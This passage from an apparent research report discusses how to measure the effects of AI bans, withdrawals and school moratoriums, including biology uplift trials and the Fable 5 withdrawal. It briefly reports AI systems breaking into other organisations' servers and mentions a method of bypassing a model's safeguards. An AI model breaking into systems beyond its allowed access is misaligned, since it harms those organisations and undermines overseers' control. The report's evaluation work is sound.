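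Rare outcomes weaken trials as well as studies of bans, but researchers who run a trial can also measure partial progress. Police records during a ban would not include people who got halfway and gave up. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate is uncertain, but it makes a fivefold improvement from those models unlikely.

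The researchers also blocked chatbots on the internet group's devices and network, and only four of the 76 people in that group reported using AI anyway. The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could contribute if those safeguards failed. A ban, by contrast, removes a product with its safeguards in place, and the people who lose it may still have access to other models.

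A trial cannot measure how many people would attempt an attack, how hard they would work at it or how often the police would stop them. Hong and colleagues paid their participants, who were mostly students, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory. A real attacker would have to find the equipment and materials, but might have years instead of eight weeks.

The choice of task also matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems. Those with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. High scores on such problems may not carry over to the laboratory. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in Hong and colleagues' trial, had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

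Trials also record what the model told people. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the conversations from Hong and colleagues' trial and found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 answered more accurately. The small effect in 2025 was therefore partly due to errors that newer models make less often, and a trial with current models could find a larger effect.

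Estimating the risk of a catastrophe from a trial still takes judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial that found chatbots made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate depends on how many people would try to cause an outbreak and how many would get caught, and no trial or ban has measured either number.

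## Which restrictions can an evaluator learn from, and what must be prepared?

Governments, courts and school districts keep restricting AI models, but few restrictions can show what a model does to its users. An evaluator should check five conditions before collecting any data:

- A comparable place keeps access.
- The timing of the restriction has nothing to do with the outcome under study.
- People's use of the model really falls.
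- The restriction lasts longer than the effect takes to appear.
- Somebody records the outcome in the same way in both places, before and during the restriction.

The answers depend on the outcome being studied as well as on the restriction. If a court blocks a chatbot because more teenagers are hurting themselves, the block's timing makes it poorly suited to a study of self-harm, but it may be fine for a study of programming. The table gives a rough judgement of four recent cases, with Italy for comparison.

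| Restriction | Comparable place with access? | Timing unrelated to the outcome? | Did use fall? | Length | Same records on both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Four weeks | Yes, for code |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | No | Yes, for most work | Yes, but older models stayed | 18 days | Yes, for code |
| New York City schools | Yes | Mostly | At school only | One school year | Within the state |
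| Los Angeles schools | Yes | Mostly | On district devices only | One school year | Within the state |
| Florida's request to a court | Only if OpenAI limits the changes to Florida | No, for harm to minors | Unknown | Unknown | Partly |

### A withdrawal with no control group

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. That Friday the US government barred all foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Access began to return on 1 July.

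The order was sudden, and the reason for it, a reported method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, was unrelated to how much work users did. But programmers in every country lost the model at the same time. If their output fell by 5% in late June, either the withdrawal or the start of the summer holidays could have caused it. The week constants in a regression would absorb both effects.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives 5:21 pm Eastern Time as the time the order arrived. Willison (2026), a programmer, tested for the loss of access with a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute, and the first failure came at 9:59 pm. An evaluator with hourly data who used the time of the order would count more than four hours of normal access as part of the withdrawal.

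Without a control region, researchers can still compare people who relied on Fable 5 with people who hardly used it:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β(Hᵢ × Offₜ) + εᵢₜ

Hᵢ is the share of a person's AI requests that went to Fable 5 before the withdrawal, and Offₜ equals 1 in periods when the model was unavailable. β is the estimated effect of going from complete reliance on the model to none. The parallel-trends assumption now has to hold between heavy and light users.

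That is hard to defend for a model that had been out for three days. The heaviest users that week may have been people in the middle of a big project, whose output would have dropped once they finished it. In this invented example, each period has the same number of working days:

| Tasks per person | Before | During the withdrawal | Change | Change if Fable 5 had stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 30 | 24 | −6 | −4 |
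| Light users | 10 | 9 | −1 | −1 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is −5, but losing the model reduced heavy users' output by only 2 tasks. Sorting people by their April use of Anthropic's older models would help, because one busy week in June would no longer determine who counts as a heavy user.

Even with parallel trends, β can be too large if the people who gain most from a model also use it most. Suppose one group sends 80% of its requests to Fable 5 and loses 8 tasks, and another sends 20% and loses 1. Scaled in proportion to 100% use, their losses would be 10 and 5 tasks. But the slope between the two groups is (8 − 1) ÷ (0.8 − 0.2) ≈ 11.7, which is larger than either group's loss.

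Because Anthropic's other models kept working after the withdrawal, the comparison also measures only Fable 5's advantage over the next best model. It cannot show what programmers would do without any AI. 9to5Mac reported that new sessions would run on the user's default model or on the older Opus 4.8. The change still hurt some users, including a ServeTheHome writer whose development project stopped because the older models were much less accurate at it.

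Fable 5's return did not exactly reverse its removal either, because Anthropic had added a stricter safety filter that flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests and passed them to Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 raised output by 10% over Opus 4.8 and the filter diverted a fifth of the work, output would recover by only about 8%. Subscribers could also use no more than half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5.

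Later changes made it possible to compare subscribers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*, the more expensive Max plans kept Fable 5 from 20 July, while Pro subscribers received a one-time $100 credit and then had to pay for each use. Max subscribers could serve as a control group, but people choose their own plan, and a Pro subscriber who depends on the model can upgrade. Regular usage limits also fell by a third that day, which affected Max subscribers too.

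### School bans and the grade cut-off

On 2 September 2026 New York City announced a one-year moratorium on students' use of generative AI through eighth grade, when most students are 13. It covers nearly 600,000 students, two thirds of the total, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). Los Angeles confirmed a ban for all grades the same day. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reported that the district has 378,000 students and that the news surprised even school board members.

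These bans meet more of the conditions than the Fable 5 withdrawal did. Thousands of other districts have no such ban, and a school year is long enough to detect at least some of the effects on learning that Strömberg and colleagues found. The best controls for New York City are probably other districts in the state, because their students take the same state tests and are under the same statewide phone ban, which began only a year earlier.

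New York's moratorium covers eighth-graders but not ninth-graders, so an evaluator can also compare the two grades. A triple difference that uses this comparison would remove the effect of anything that changed scores equally in both grades, such as a new city curriculum.

In practice, ninth-graders in New York have little access to AI at school either. The city's pilot programmes can admit at most 50,000 high school students, about one in six. In *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), the mayor said nobody in the pilots would use the tools for more than 45 minutes a week. Averaged over all high school students, that is at most seven and a half minutes each a week. Career courses allow some more use, but the difference in access between eighth and ninth grade is probably too small to change test scores noticeably.

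Other things change at the same cut-off between eighth and ninth grade. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* sets out new screen-time rules: no individual screen use up to second grade, and recommended daily limits of 30 minutes in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes in grades 6 to 8. High schools have no such limit, but their students must take two lessons about AI. If eighth-graders' reading improved, less screen time could be the reason. Most students also change schools before ninth grade, and the state's yearly reading and maths tests stop after eighth.

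Scores in New York could also have been moving away from those in other districts before the moratorium, because districts closed for different lengths of time during the pandemic and each new group of students lost school at a different age. This year's eighth-graders were in first grade when schools closed in spring 2020, and last year's were in second grade. An evaluator should plot several years of scores by grade, leaving out years with unusual testing, before trusting either comparison.

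Students can also keep using AI at home. When a reporter raised this at the press conference, Samuels said the city would help teachers deal with outside use. Dale reports that the Los Angeles district cannot stop students from doing schoolwork with AI on personal devices unless they sign in with their district profile. Suppose a student used AI for 20 minutes a week at school and 60 minutes at home, and a ban ends the school use but adds 10 minutes at home. Total use falls from 80 minutes to 70, or by an eighth. If giving up AI completely would raise an exam score by 4 points, and the effect is proportional to use, the ban would raise the score by half a point.

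Two comparisons inside the districts look more promising than New York's grade cut-off. One is between New York schools. The city is removing or disabling the AI in more than 38 products, and some schools must have used those products far more than others. If the suppliers still have last year's usage records, an evaluator could compare schools that lost a lot of AI with schools that lost little. The suppliers' records matter because reporters at the press conference said that earlier in the summer the city had no list of the AI products in its schools.

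In Los Angeles, an evaluator can compare older and younger seventh-graders. Before the ban, students could use approved AI tools from age 13, after a lesson on digital citizenship, a district spokesperson told K-12 Dive. Seventh-graders therefore gained access when they turned 13, which was early in the school year for those born in autumn and the next summer for the youngest. Under the ban, nobody gains access. If AI had been affecting learning, the test-score gap between the two groups should change in 2026–27. Both groups sit in the same classrooms under the same screen-time rules, and comparing the gap between years cancels out the usual advantage of being older. The weakness is again that nobody knows how many 13-year-olds used the approved tools.

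Control districts may also start their own bans during the year. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that candidates for Chicago's school board were signing a pledge for a three-year moratorium. A district that starts a ban should leave the control group on that date, as with any staggered bans. Restrictions in the two largest districts could also change the AI products that students in the control districts use. An expert told Education Week (2026) that these restrictions can push companies to remove the most problematic features from their products.

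New York's advisory group will report in April 2027, before the school year ends and before that spring's test results are available. An evaluator who wants to measure the moratorium's effect on learning will have to keep collecting data after the city has decided whether to extend it.

### Bans imposed because harm was rising

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over what his office called "ongoing harm to Floridians". On 28 September he asked for a temporary injunction. *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the injunction would keep minors off ChatGPT, limit the chatbot's human-like features and stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that his reasons included harm to minors and a wave of incidents in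 which OpenAI's systems had broken into other organisations' servers.

Harm is a good reason to restrict a chatbot, but it makes the restriction's effect harder to measure, because governments act when incident counts are unusually high, and such counts tend to fall again whatever anyone does. Suppose every state normally has 100 incidents a month, and one state bans a chatbot after a month with 130. The ban has no effect, but the state's count returns to 100 while other states stay at 100. A difference-in-differences estimate that uses the 130-incident month as its baseline would wrongly credit the ban with preventing 30 incidents a month.

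| Share of the rise that would have lasted | Incidents next month | Apparent effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | −30 (−23%) |
| Half | 115 | −15 (−12%) |
| Nine tenths | 127 | −3 (−2%) |

If r is the share of the rise that would have lasted, the false effect is −(1 − r) × (130 − 100). This is regression to the mean. If incidents are independent, chance alone would produce about 1.4 months a year with 130 or more incidents somewhere among fifty states. If a state bans the chatbot whenever that happens, bans that have no effect will regularly appear to reduce incidents.

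The bias can also hide a benefit. Suppose incidents in one state are climbing by 10 a month because a risky new feature is spreading there. They reach 130 in the month before a ban, and would reach 140 the next month without it. The ban prevents 10 incidents, so the count stays at 130. Incidents in other states are flat, so the estimated effect is zero.

Leaving the worst months out of the baseline removes the error if the spike was due to chance. But a baseline that reaches further back may cover a different product. Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* notes that many incidents in the complaint involved GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026. OpenAI also launched a separate ChatGPT for teenagers in August. If the old version had caused 20 incidents a month in Florida and 10 in each other state, retiring it would have reduced incidents more in Florida.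 With a 12-month baseline that included four months before the retirement, an October ban that had no effect would appear to prevent about 3 incidents a month.

A better remedy is to compare the banning state with states that had the same rise but did not impose a ban. If their numbers also fall back by 15, subtracting their change gives the correct answer of zero. The evaluator should match states on several months of data, because matching on a single bad month may pair a state that had bad luck with one where harm is always high.

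Legal procedure can also help, because it can delay a ban for reasons unrelated to the latest harm figures. In September a federal judge returned Florida's case to the state courts because the federal court lacked jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Florida still went to court because of harm, so the date of an order would be closer to random than the choice of state.

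Even a successful request might leave no control group. Scribner notes that OpenAI could use people's locations to change ChatGPT only in Florida, or could change it nationwide. With a nationwide change, Georgia would lose the same features on the same day, and an evaluator would have no comparison group, as with the Fable 5 withdrawal.

National blocks also differ in how much an evaluator can learn from them. Italy's data protection authority blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025 over its handling of personal data, a reason unrelated to most outcomes. But the chatbot had only just become popular, so few Italians relied on it yet. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked xAI's chatbot Grok in January 2026 because people were using it to make sexual images of real people. A fall in such images afterwards would be weak evidence that the blocks worked, because the governments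 acted at the height of the problem and xAI also restricted image editing that month.

### What to prepare before a ban

Restrictions leave little time to plan. Fable 5 users had a few hours' notice, and New York announced its moratorium eight days before the first day of school. Education Week reported that parents in Los Angeles came to a meeting to demand a moratorium that was already in place. An evaluator who starts work on the day of a ban can still download public records such as GitHub's, but has missed the chance to survey people about their use of the model beforehand.

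The evaluator therefore needs usage data first. For each region, these data should regularly record how many people use the model, how often and for what, ideally with a small survey that also covers rival models. Without them, an evaluator can't distinguish a weak effect on many people from a strong effect on a few. Both Italian studies have this problem.

The evaluator should then publish a dated plan that specifies one main outcome, the regression, the length of the baseline and the rule for choosing control regions. For studies of programmers, the plan should specify whether weeks without activity count as zero, a choice that may explain why the two Italian studies disagree about beginners. It should also include replacements in case some control regions start their own bans, and a list of the holidays, exams and product launches expected in the next few months.

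The plan should also include placebo tests for past periods and other regions. Publishing all of them before a ban prevents anyone from later picking the two or three that look best.

The spread of the placebo estimates gives a standard error that includes regional shocks, and with it the smallest effect the study could reliably detect. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, it is about

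smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × standard error

Bonabi and colleagues' standard error was about 2.2 points on the logarithmic scale, so the smallest drop they could reliably detect was about 6%, almost exactly the drop they reported. If country shocks raise the standard error to 3.4 points, the smallest detectable drop is about 9%. If only 15% of output comes from people who lose access, detecting a 21% loss in their output, as implied by the Copilot field experiment, would require a standard error of 1.1 points.

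An evaluator who works this out beforehand may decide not to run the study, or to choose a more common outcome. If the study goes ahead and finds nothing, readers will know which effects it could have missed, which will almost always include small effects on rare harms.

During the ban, the evaluator should measure evasion every week, because it can change quickly. In a short survey, the evaluator can ask people whether they still use the model, how they access it and what they use instead. The survey should also cover the control regions, where use may be growing.

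The evaluator should plan separately for the end of a ban. Italians had more than two weeks' notice that ChatGPT might return, and New York will review its policy after a year. The evaluator should say in advance how large a recovery would support the original estimate and how many weeks to allow for it. The evaluator must also record what changed in the product, because the version that returns may have new filters or limits, as Fable 5 did.

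### What only the provider knows

Several of these measurements are cheap for the company that runs the model and almost impossible for anyone else.

| Record | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Requests per account and region before the ban | The provider |
| Which of its models people used instead | The provider |
| Attempts to connect from the banned region | The provider |
| Accounts that pay in one country and connect from another | The provider |
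| Use of rival models | Rival companies, or a survey |
| Time spent in AI apps on school devices | The school district |
| Code, exam marks and injuries | GitHub, schools and hospitals |

A user who pays with an Italian card and starts connecting from Switzerland on the first day of a ban is probably using a VPN. Some of these users will be travelling, but the provider can subtract the number who did the same in an ordinary week. Researchers who studied Italy's ban had to use Google searches to guess at evasion.

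Such records may not last. Anthropic said in June that it was keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. If it deletes conversations after that, those from launch week would have been gone by mid-July. For most purposes, daily totals by region, type of task and level of earlier use would be enough, and a provider can save those without keeping the conversations.

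The provider also has an interest in the result, since a large loss of output makes a ban look harmful. An outside evaluator should therefore agree with the provider on the exact tables before a ban begins, and receive them whatever they show. Records held by others can be used to check the provider's data. In Los Angeles, the district's software can log the use of each app to the second, but only on devices it manages.

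### Releasing a model in stages

A company can avoid most of these problems by choosing at random which regions receive a new model first. For example, it could randomly split 20 similar regions into two groups of ten and make the second group wait eight weeks. Which regions start early would then not depend on whether harm was rising there or how keen their programmers were.

The estimate is also far more precise than one from a single ban. Suppose that when access doesn't change, each region's output varies from one period to the next with a standard deviation of 3 points, independently of the other regions.

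| Design with 20 regions | Standard error | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| One banned region, 19 controls | 3.1 | 8.6 points |
| Ten early regions, ten late regions | 1.3 | 3.8 points |

A permutation test can also produce very small p-values, because there are 184,756 ways to divide 20 regions into two groups of ten.

Randomising individual accounts would be even more precise, since regional shocks would affect both groups equally. But colleagues share answers and accounts, and an experiment on individuals would miss effects that appear only when a whole region has the model, such as fewer public questions on Stack Overflow. New York could run a similar experiment in its high schools. Any high school may apply for a pilot, and the city reviews applications case by case. If more schools qualify than the city has room for, a lottery would create a fair control group at almost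 no cost.

Staged release measures the effect of first getting a model, but not the effect of losing it after months of relying on it. People in the late regions may use a VPN or put off work until they get access, and a company competing with rivals may refuse to wait eight weeks. If the company was going to release the model everywhere anyway, making half of the regions wait exposes fewer people to it, and the company can stop if something goes wrong. This weakens the ethical objection to using staged release to study dangerous uses.

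A company can also randomise when users regain access to a model. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, and The Decoder reports that it later acknowledged demand had been hard to manage. It could have restored the model to a random half of accounts that day and to the rest a week later. That would have eased the demand and provided the control group that the withdrawal lacked.
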